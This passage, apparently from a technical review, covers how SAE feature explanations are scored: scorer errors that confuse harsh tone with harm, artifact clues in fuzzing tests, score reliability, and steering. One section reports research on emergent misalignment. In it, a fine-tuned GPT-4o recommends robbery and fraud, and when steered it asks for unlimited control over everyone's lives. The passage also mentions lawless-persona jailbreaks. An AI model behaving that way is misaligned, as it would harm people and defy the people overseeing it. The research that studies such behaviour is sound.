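The tone label would lead 72 to 8 on the 80 distractors if the scorer applied every label correctly, but real scorers make mistakes. Random mistakes shrink the gap between two labels, while a scorer that confuses harshness with harm can remove the gap or make a correct label look wrong. The way a program builds the test items can also let a scorer do well without using the explanation.

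### Random mistakes and consistent confusion

Suppose the scorer misjudges whether a text fits a label at random, with rate $e$. A label with a true accuracy of $a$ loses a point when the scorer misjudges a text that the label gets right, and gains an undeserved one when the scorer misjudges a text that the label gets wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a,$$

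and the gap between two labels shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. With $e = 0.25$, scores of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.70 and 0.30. At $e = 0.5$ the scorer is guessing and the gap is zero.

Random mistakes weaken the comparison without favouring either label. If the mistakes under the two labels are independent, a scorer with $e = 0.25$ gives both labels the same verdict on about 30 of the 80 distractors. The tone label then does better on about 41 of the other 50 and worse on about 9, which still gives $p \approx 6\times10^{-6}$.

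Consistent confusion is a bigger problem. If the scorer reads "harmful" as "harsh", it gives the same verdicts under the content and tone labels, so both score 72 of 80 and no disputed texts remain. The next table shows an invented feature that follows harm, firing on 36 of 40 neutral-harmful texts and 4 of 40 harsh-harmless ones. The content label is correct for this feature, but its score depends on how the scorer reads "harmful".

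| How the scorer reads the content label | Right about harsh-harmless texts | Right about neutral-harmful texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 72 of 80 |
| As "harsh" | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Correctly, but missing harm in calm wording | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| Correctly, but also accepting harsh harmless texts | 4 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 40 of 80 |

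In the second row, the tone label also gets 8 of 80, so a researcher might conclude that the feature is unrelated to either property. In the third row, the scorer treats the content label as "harsh and harmful", and in the fourth, as "harsh or harmful".

Adding the two labels' accuracies can reveal some of these errors. When the scorer makes random mistakes at equal rates, the sum stays at one on average, as with 0.70 and 0.30. But if the scorer reads "harmful" as "harsh", the sum becomes 1.8 for the tone feature and 0.2 for the harm feature.

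### Whether current models confuse tone with harm

Reclaimed slurs are a severe test because they are harsh words used in a friendly way. Chance and Chang (November 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models on the 300 posts of the IYKYK corpus. The models agreed poorly with the community's majority judgment (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, a moderation model for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

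The effect of definitions matters here because an explanation is also a definition that a model has to apply. Chance and Chang found that definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. The models repeated the supplied vocabulary whichever answer they gave. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, a sentence allowing reclaimed language lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of these models date from 2024, and a post's meaning can depend on who wrote it, so the results probably overstate how hard it is to judge a scathing film review.

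*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar confusion in ordinary text. The researchers had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day and ran hate-speech classifiers on them. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate instead of expressing it.

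GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones as well. This is less serious than it sounds because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Even a model that rarely flagged harmless tweets would have low precision on this set, but it could still do well on a balanced set of distractors.

The memes labelled by Herrmann and colleagues show why overall accuracy can't rule out that a model is confusing tone with content. Without extra training, GPT-5.1 was right about incivility for 74% of the memes and about intolerance for 81%. It wrongly flagged 21% of the tolerant memes as intolerant and missed 16% of the intolerant ones. Given the proportions in the dataset, a model that ignored content and labelled every uncivil meme intolerant and every civil one tolerant would have the same accuracy on intolerance and the same two error rates. The match is probably a coincidence,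 since GPT-5.1 often disagreed with the annotators about incivility when asked about it directly. But only separate error rates for civil tolerant, civil intolerant, uncivil tolerant and uncivil intolerant memes could distinguish a model that judges content from one that judges tone.

Alarming words alone seem to cause fewer errors in recent models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its moderation model wrongly flagged only 4% of XSTest's safe questions, such as one about how not to "bomb" a school test. Other moderation models still make this mistake. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists harmless prompts that its model flagged because of "charge", "punish" or "burn it down". It also describes the model mistaking the mention of a sensitive subject for approval of it, which would make the content and intent labels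 harder to separate. Some of GLiGuard's apparent errors are debatable because the flagged text was arguably harmful. XSTest's questions are also mostly matter-of-fact in tone, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how a model would handle scathing reviews.

Models also often make the opposite error and miss harm in calm wording. In *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian hate-speech dataset, two models trained for the task averaged an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate but scored 3 and 6 on implicit hate. Implicit texts were 7% of the hateful texts but about 31% of the hateful texts that one trained model missed. The share was 22% for GPT-5, which also flagged neutral metaphors as hate. A scorer can therefore make both errors, and fixing one may worsen the other.

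Politely worded fraud may be harder to judge than calmly worded violence. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models whether users' requests were safe. For violence, crime and similar subjects, none of the six rated more than about 7% of the English requests safe. For subjects such as financial advice, the share ranged from 13% with Gemma to 81% with Llama. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a request for financial advice can be harmless or risky depending on the details. An explicit plan to steal someone's savings is less ambiguous, but the result is still a reason not to use one model's harm ratings as the standard.

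Coded language is even harder to interpret. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, selected 100 obscure messages from cybercrime-related chats. The open model GPT-OSS-120B recovered the meaning of 37 when it saw only the message, and 58 when it also saw the 20 messages before and after each one. People without specialist knowledge recovered about 3 and 5 under the same conditions, and needed the full chat history and outside resources to reach 63. The model often took a coded phrase literally when the literal meaning made sense. This is another reason to state the harm plainly in a distractor.

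### Comparing the scorer with human ratings

In the studies above, models mostly judged hate or safety in general, and newer scorers may do better. A researcher can measure the scorer's error directly, because people have already rated the tone and harm of every distractor. The scorer answers two questions about each text in separate runs: is the wording hostile, contemptuous or scathing, and does the text contain violence, fraud or other serious harm? The questions should use the labels' wording, and the texts should be in the same batches as in the detection test. The researcher then compares the answers with the human ratings for each kind of text.

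Invented results for one scorer might look like this.

| Question | Agrees with people on harsh-harmless texts | Agrees with people on neutral-harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wording hostile? | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Is the content harmful? | 36 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

This scorer classifies tone well but misses harm in 18 of the 40 calm texts, an error rate of 0.45. If those errors are unrelated to whether the feature fires, a content label with a true accuracy of 0.90 on these texts would score only $0.45 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.54$. The researcher should change scorers or make the label more explicit before testing any features.

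It is possible to correct for random error by solving the earlier equation for the true accuracy. If $m$ is the measured accuracy,

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

The correction brings a measured 0.70 with $e = 0.25$ back to 0.90, but it also multiplies the sampling error by $1/(1-2e)$, which is 2 here and 10 when $e$ is 0.45. The error rate is also uncertain, since four mistakes in 40 texts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 24%.

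A better method leaves out the scorer and compares each label's saved predictions directly with where the feature fires. If the content label is right about 72 distractors by this method and 40 with the scorer, the scorer caused the difference.

The scorer's refusals need a separate count. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases where models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive wording, a task much like writing calm versions of threats. Swearwords appeared in about 50%, 60% and 20% of the refused texts from three datasets, and the paper concludes that toxic meaning triggers refusal more than swearing does. A scorer that refuses in the same way would refuse more of the harmful distractors than of the scathing reviews. If the program records a refusal as "does not fire", the content label loses points on those texts whenever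 the feature fires. It is fairer to leave a refused text out for every label and report how many texts of each kind the scorer refused.

### High scores without an explanation

Some test items give away the answer through the way they are built. Chen tested this with rules that use information about how a program built an item, but not the explanation or the words of the text.

The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia. Chen studied 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, most with 20 activating and 5 non-activating examples. In an activating example, the program marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the example's highest. In each non-activating example, it marks as many tokens as the activating examples have above zero on average, rounded up. More tokens are above zero than above the 30% cutoff, so the non-activating examples usually have more marks, 3.6 on average compared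 with 1.9.

A rule can therefore answer "no" whenever an example has the non-activating number of marks and "yes" otherwise. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations. Chen had to tell the rule which number to look for. A version that used only the marks reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

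Other test sets contain similar clues. In 91% of Neuronpedia's 17-token activating excerpts for GPT-2, the feature is strongest on the middle token. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five texts that activate a neuron most come first in the file.

| Test | Information the rule uses | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 features | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 features (27 tests) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
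| Simulation, Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts | Which token is in the middle | 0.720 | 0.478 |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons | Which five texts come first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

By default, the current version of Delphi marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating example, but only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark there, so the mark's position is a clue to which kind of example it is. A rule based only on that token reached 0.978 on examples that Chen built in the same way.

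A rule's success doesn't show that the language models used the same clue. The models did not reject activating examples more often when those examples had the number of marks typical of non-activating ones. Chen also rebuilt the fuzzing tests, giving the non-activating examples the same sets of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, the only original scorer Chen could rerun, changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed some sign of using a different clue, whether the middle token was marked. It accepted activating examples 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark, although those examples may be harder.

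Chen did not show that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong. Chen could retest only one published difference between SAEs, which was 0.03 and changed by 0.004 without the clues from the marks. A separate test found no evidence that the position clue had reordered features, but that test was weak, since it also found nothing when Chen planted a position clue in half the features. Chen's results therefore give more reason to distrust the level of a score, such as 0.84, than the order of two scores from the same items.

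Correcting how the excerpts are built lets us measure how much the explanation contributes. For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from web text so that the strongest token could fall anywhere. The middle-token rule then scored 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers instead of writing text, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones, so both simulators were clearly using the explanations. Jev's 0.331 is lower than its 0.478 on the original excerpts, but in a follow-up test, most of that drop came from the longer excerpts and almost none from moving the strongest token.

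Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation $e$ only if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{score}(e) > S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S,$$

where $S$ is the best score from a set of rules that ignore the explanation and $\tilde e$ is a shuffled explanation. There is also a limit on what a rule can earn from the marks. If 70% of activating examples and 20% of non-activating ones have exactly two marks, a rule that checks for two marks gets a balanced accuracy of $(0.70+0.80)/2 = 0.75$. If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, every such rule gets 0.5.

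When two labels are tested on the same items, the scorer sees the same clues for both. If it relied on these clues for half of the items, it would give both labels the same verdicts there, and the gap between their scores would shrink by half. But a clue can favour one label if it coincides with a kind of text. Suppose all the scathing reviews are long, all the polite frauds are short, and the scorer tends to answer "yes" to long texts. The tone label then gains points for a feature that fires on reviews, however the label is worded.

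### Changes of corpus, sample, explainer and wording

Even without such clues, a second run of the same pipeline can give a feature a very different score. van der Ben and colleagues tested about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one choice at a time: the collection of text (they used four), the activating examples, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), or the wording of the explanation. They always used Gemini Flash as the scorer.

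They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps its score. The team treats values below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. The table gives the results for Pythia first, then Apertus.

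| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing is the least reliable because it is poor in every row, including the last, where the explanation's meaning stays the same. When only the sample changes, it is the steadiest of the three, though still poor. It may be sensitive to wording because the scorer has to decide whether particular tokens fit the explanation. For example, "hostile words" and "hostile remarks" describe the same texts, but a scorer might accept a mark on "worm" more readily if the explanation says "hostile words".

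The ICC can be low even when scores change little, if all features have nearly the same true score. A low value across collections can also reflect a real difference in how a feature behaves, since a feature for legal language may behave differently on computer code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text, so subject matter can't explain all of it.

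Average scores hide how much the ranking of features depends on the sample. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections, but the ten highest-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the ten highest on another about as little as chance would predict. The type of SAE mattered much less than the pipeline. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

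These results concern the ranking of features, so they don't directly measure how reliably a tone label beats a content label on one feature. Testing both labels on the same texts removes some of the variation, but the wording of each label can still affect its score. If the scorer classifies 72 distractors correctly with the label "hostile or scathing wording" and 55 with "an aggressive, contemptuous tone", a tone label's lead of ten distractors over the content label could be due to phrasing.

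### SAEs with random components

An explanation can also score well on a feature that the SAE barely learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some components held at or near random values. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each of 200 features per SAE, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts. Average accuracy was 0.87 for SAEs with near-random components and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

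In the version that came closest, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction during training. That is a tight restriction, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder can still learn within this limit, and the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, trains freely. When the team fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The results therefore don't show that any random direction is as easy to explain as a trained feature.

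A score of 0.87 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, because a language model's activations contain a lot of structure and a nearly arbitrary direction can pick out texts with something in common. The explanation of such a feature may still be accurate. For example, if a feature from a near-random SAE fires on scathing reviews and threats but not on polite fraud, "hostile wording" correctly describes when it fires, even if the model has no single internal direction for hostility.

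Korznikov and colleagues used random non-activating texts, which rarely expose explanations that are too broad, so harder texts might reveal a larger gap between trained and near-random SAEs. To check this with the distractors, a researcher could select features from both kinds of SAE that fire on threats and measure the effect of tone on each. If near-random features separate tone from harm as cleanly as trained ones, a clean result for a trained feature is little evidence of what the SAE learned.

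### Controls for comparing two labels

The following controls address the errors described above. Each mostly requires another run on the same texts, which takes little work for a test of 80 distractors.

- Shuffled explanations: score explanations of several unrelated features on the same items. Their balanced accuracy should be close to 0.5. If "plural nouns" does nearly as well as the tone label, the score reflects the items or the scorer's habits.
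- Rules that ignore the explanation: report the best result from rules based on text length, the number of marks and the position of the marks. Choose the rules in advance, because a search through hundreds of them will find one that does well by chance.
- A second scorer: use a model from a different developer and compare both scorers with the human ratings for each kind of text. Agreement between the scorers is not enough, because both may miss harm in calm wording.
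- Repeated samples: test the labels on a new set of distractors about other topics, and try two or three paraphrases of each label. The lead of one label over the other should be larger than the differences between paraphrases of the same label.
- Matched length and marks: give the four kinds of text similar lengths, and make sure that the number and position of the marks don't reveal whether the feature fires. In ordinary fuzzing tests, a program can do this by copying sets of marks from activating examples to non-activating ones. Among the distractors, the reviews and the frauds should have similar numbers of marks in similar positions.

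## Checking an explanation against the feature's effect on output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation test an explanation of where a feature fires, but a feature also affects what the model writes next. A feature that fires on harsh wording might make the model ruder or more willing to give harmful advice. In the second case, the tone label correctly describes where the feature fires, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the feature is harmless.

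*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, these findings suggest a feature for trade wars, bidding wars and the like, which neither would suggest alone.

### Steering a feature

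Researchers test a feature's effect by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it writes. The usual method adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_f$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at the SAE's layer, $d_f$ is the decoder direction of feature $f$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The researcher then compares the model's answers with and without steering. Ablation is a gentler method that sets the feature's value to zero, so it changes nothing on texts where the feature is inactive.

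Features that respond clearly to certain words are often poor for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that fires strongly on "primary". Steering with it had no clear effect at low strengths, and at a high strength the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with another feature produced fluent sentences about hair, although the tokens that activate it most have no visible connection with hair.

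Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much steering raises the probability of tokens on the list. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, while those in late layers mostly had high output scores. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. But a list of 20 tokens can't capture hostile wording or harmful intent in general, so a low input score is not evidence against a tone label.

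### Scoring an explanation of the output

A language model can score an explanation of a feature's effect on output much as it scores an explanation of the texts that activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a judge model the explanation and three sets of texts written by the model under study. They amplified the feature while the model wrote one set, and random features while it wrote the other two. The judge picks the set that best fits the explanation, so guessing is right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge was right 49% of the time with explanations based on activating texts, and 55% to 57% with explanations based on the tokens that the feature promotes. *SAEExplainer* uses the same kind of test and reports separate input and output scores.

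Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring, which uses probabilities instead of a choice:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the explanation, and $i$ and $g$ are continuations that the model writes with and without steering. The scorer's probability for the explanation given a continuation is $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. If the scorer gives the explanation "insults" a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the unsteered text, that prompt contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. An explanation that fits both texts equally well scores zero.

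Very strong steering can make a model write the same words after every prompt, which is trivial to explain. The team therefore compared features at a fixed strength, measured by the average KL divergence that steering causes in the model's next-token probabilities.

For each feature, they took 40 passages and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fired. They used 10 of these prompts to write an explanation from the tokens whose probability rose most, and the other 30 to score it. The model wrote at most eight new tokens per prompt. That is enough for an insult but rarely for harmful advice, so this version is better for checking claims about tone than claims about harm.

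At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This shows that some features have a clear effect on output even though the texts that activate them are hard to describe. One such feature, with a detection score of only 0.6, makes the model write words about reputation. The result doesn't show that accurate input explanations predict effects badly, because the intervention scores applied to separate explanations of the features' output. There was little correlation in early layers, where steering had little explainable effect, or at layer 41, for unclear reasons. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole SAEs instead of single features and also reports a gap between how interpretable they are and how well they steer.

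### High-scoring explanations of neurons with little effect

Good explanation scores also failed to predict effects in an earlier study of neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations from OpenAI had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and wrote new sentences to test those explanations. The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, and among these neurons, explanations with higher simulation scores did not do better on the new sentences.

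The team then tested the neurons' effects on output by swapping their activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran tests like this for explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places, using the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations for each. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. They had more effect on the number task, but far less than neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words.

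Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour. Neurons are a harder case than SAE features, because a model often spreads one concept over many neurons. The study therefore shows that a high score doesn't guarantee an effect, but we can't infer from it how often SAE features have the effects their labels suggest.

### Ten features that make GPT-4o misaligned

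Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead chose features by their effects and explained them afterwards. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

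The team selected the features in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts, ranked the features by how much their average value had risen, and kept the top 1,000. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
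4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest one that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. To explain the ten features, the team read the web pages and chats that activated them most, used explanations written by OpenAI's o3 model, and listed the tokens that each decoder direction promotes. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the team's explanations.

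| Feature | Name | Explanation | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | Tone and content |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that encourages unethical or reckless schemes | Tone and content |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic or satirical tone in reported speech | Tone |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic exchanges | Tone and genre |
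| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense | Tone and content |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from various franchises | Genre and content |
| #401 | Misc. fiction/narration | Text of mixed genres | Genre |
| #249 | Understatement | Played-down events in fiction | Tone |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky, negative reviews | Tone |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Genre |

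Amplifying any of the ten features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing them made the misaligned versions behave better. Feature #10 had the strongest effect. Amplifying it made the model answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives, without using any insults.

The features also caused different kinds of misbehaviour. Amplifying feature #10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas amplifying feature #31 did cause factual errors. Feature #55 had the most influence on how many answers were satirical or absurd.

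Scathing reviews are harmless, so even if "scathing review" is an accurate explanation of #269, it doesn't help predict what happens when someone amplifies the feature. Similarly, it would be hard to predict from "sarcasm" that amplifying #31 would produce factual errors.

### What the explanation of the toxic persona establishes

The evidence for naming feature #10 "toxic persona" includes both tone and content. On web pages, the feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. The tokens it promotes include "killing", "executions" and "assault". Wang and colleagues conclude that it corresponds to toxic or intentionally harmful behaviours, speech patterns and meanings.

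Some of the strongest chat examples are crude, such as a request to make offensive jokes even more offensive. But another strong example uses businesslike language to give instructions for a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. This is close to a neutral-harmful text, so hostile wording can't be the whole explanation.

Harmful aims can't be the whole explanation either. The team sorted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, into those that assign the model a lawless character and those that use other tricks. People use both kinds to obtain forbidden answers, but the peak value of #10 distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.93. This supports the word "persona", but lawless characters often have a distinctive way of speaking, so the result doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of content. Measuring how often #10 fires on the four kinds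 of text would separate these effects.

### Whether the ten features share one "bad" direction

The feature labels give little evidence that GPT-4o has a single direction running from good to bad, or that training on bad advice pushes the model along it. A scathing review is negative in tone without being wicked, and first-person narrative is neither negative nor wicked. A reader may still draw that conclusion after seeing "toxic", "sarcastic", "conflict" and "scathing" in one list, because all of these features can seem to represent badness.

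The steering results don't depend on the features' names. If we renamed #269 "restaurant vocabulary", amplifying it would produce the same answers, so wrong names would not undermine the finding that these features can cause misalignment. However, the steering results don't show that the features share a good-versus-bad direction, because the way the team selected them guarantees some common effect.

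To see why, let $g$ be the change in activations that raises the misalignment score fastest. A small amount of steering along a feature's direction $d_i$ changes the score by roughly

$$\alpha\,(g\cdot d_i).$$

Features that raise the score have directions that point partly along $g$. Ten orthogonal directions could all do this, with equal cosines of up to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with $g$. If the grader had rewarded answers in verse, the same procedure would have selected ten features that point partly towards verse.

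The direct evidence suggests that the features are related but distinct. Wang and colleagues found that the ten directions are more similar to each other than random directions are, but not equivalent. The different misbehaviours of #10 and #31 are consistent with that finding. They also describe a study in which Soligo and co-authors found one direction that induces general misalignment and others that induce specific kinds. A general direction may therefore exist, but it doesn't describe all of the misbehaviour.

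*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether a persona structure in a model's activations is merely style. Qwen2.5-14B processed identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations shared a core of several dimensions across four subjects, and about 82% of this core lay outside a similar core for style. Steering the original model with the persona structure produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. The style contrasts included formal versus casual wording. A contrast between hostile and friendly wording might overlap more with the persona core, so the result doesn't rule out that the core reflects hostile tone.

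Feature explanations carry some information about effects on output. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, chose about 30 features in each of four open models, partly because their explanations mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or a mocking tone. Only 20% of these candidates caused misalignment when amplified. In the three models with a random comparison, the chosen features produced an average of 2% to 5% misaligned answers at their most effective strength, while random features from the same pool produced 0.2% or less. The team also favoured features whose values had risen after training on several subjects, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

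The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B had different effects on the output for the same prompt. One led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and the third to rhetoric about mass mobilisation. Calling all three outputs "bad" would be fair but would hide these differences.

### Features chosen with a list of swearwords

Researchers who want to reduce toxic output often choose features by the texts that activate them. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), Goyal, Rathi and colleagues ran a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They took the five features with the highest activations and the ten that fired on the most tokens, then discarded any whose Neuronpedia explanations seemed irrelevant. This left three to eight features per layer for each method.

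They steered away from these features on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and measured the toxicity of the output with an automatic detector. Suppressing one GPT-2 feature strongly enough to bring the toxicity score close to zero left nearly all of the text incoherent. Gemma's score fell to 0.11, and its text stayed about as fluent as before.

A list of swearwords can find features for swearing, contempt or slurs, but it can't show which of these a feature responds to. It also gives no reason to select a feature that fires on a calm plan to poison someone, because the list contains no such plan. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss unclear or context-dependent toxicity. Checking the candidates against their explanations can't recover features that were never candidates, and it can keep or drop a candidate because of a mistaken label.

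The study defines toxicity in terms of profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, so a lower toxicity score doesn't show that the model gives less harmful advice. When the team asked a steered chat version of Gemma about the history and harm of offensive words, it gave much the same information as it had without steering, with some of the words censored or garbled. The team considered this ideal because the model had kept its knowledge. The result also suggests that the steering acted largely on vocabulary.

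### Grading tone and harm separately

After steering a feature, a researcher should have the model's answers graded separately for hostile wording and harmful content. In this invented example, features A and B both fire on hostile wording, so a tone label is correct for both. The table sorts the model's answers to 100 ordinary questions under each condition.

| Condition | Harsh, harmful | Harsh, harmless | Neutral, harmful | Neutral, harmless |
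|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Random feature | 0 | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Feature A | 5 | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Feature B | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |

A grader that counted every harsh or harmful answer as "bad" would score A at 70 and B at 55, so A would look worse even though B makes 50 of the answers harmful and A only 10. Steering the random feature at the same strength shows that neither result is a side effect of disturbing the model.

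The rubric that Wang and colleagues used partly separates tone from harm. It has a category for obviously satirical answers, which the grader must not use for harmful answers, even if they seem to be jokes. This makes the grader less likely to mistake satire for harm or to miss harm presented as satire. A second rating for hostility would also show whether #269 makes GPT-4o's answers scathing, harmful or both.

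The description of a feature should consist of two claims, each with its own evidence, because either could be wrong while the other is right. For feature B, the input claim is that it fires on hostile wording whether or not the content is harmful, based on its firing rates on held-out texts. The output claim is that amplifying it at a stated strength raises the share of harmful answers from 1% to 50% on these questions.

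Even a correct claim about a feature's effect on output applies only to the strengths tested, which may be far above the feature's usual values. To find out whether the feature matters in normal use, the researcher can give the model hostile but harmless messages that activate the feature, then compare the answers with those the model gives to the same messages when the feature is set to zero. If the share of harmful answers stays the same, the feature's normal activation on those messages does not cause the harmful answers.
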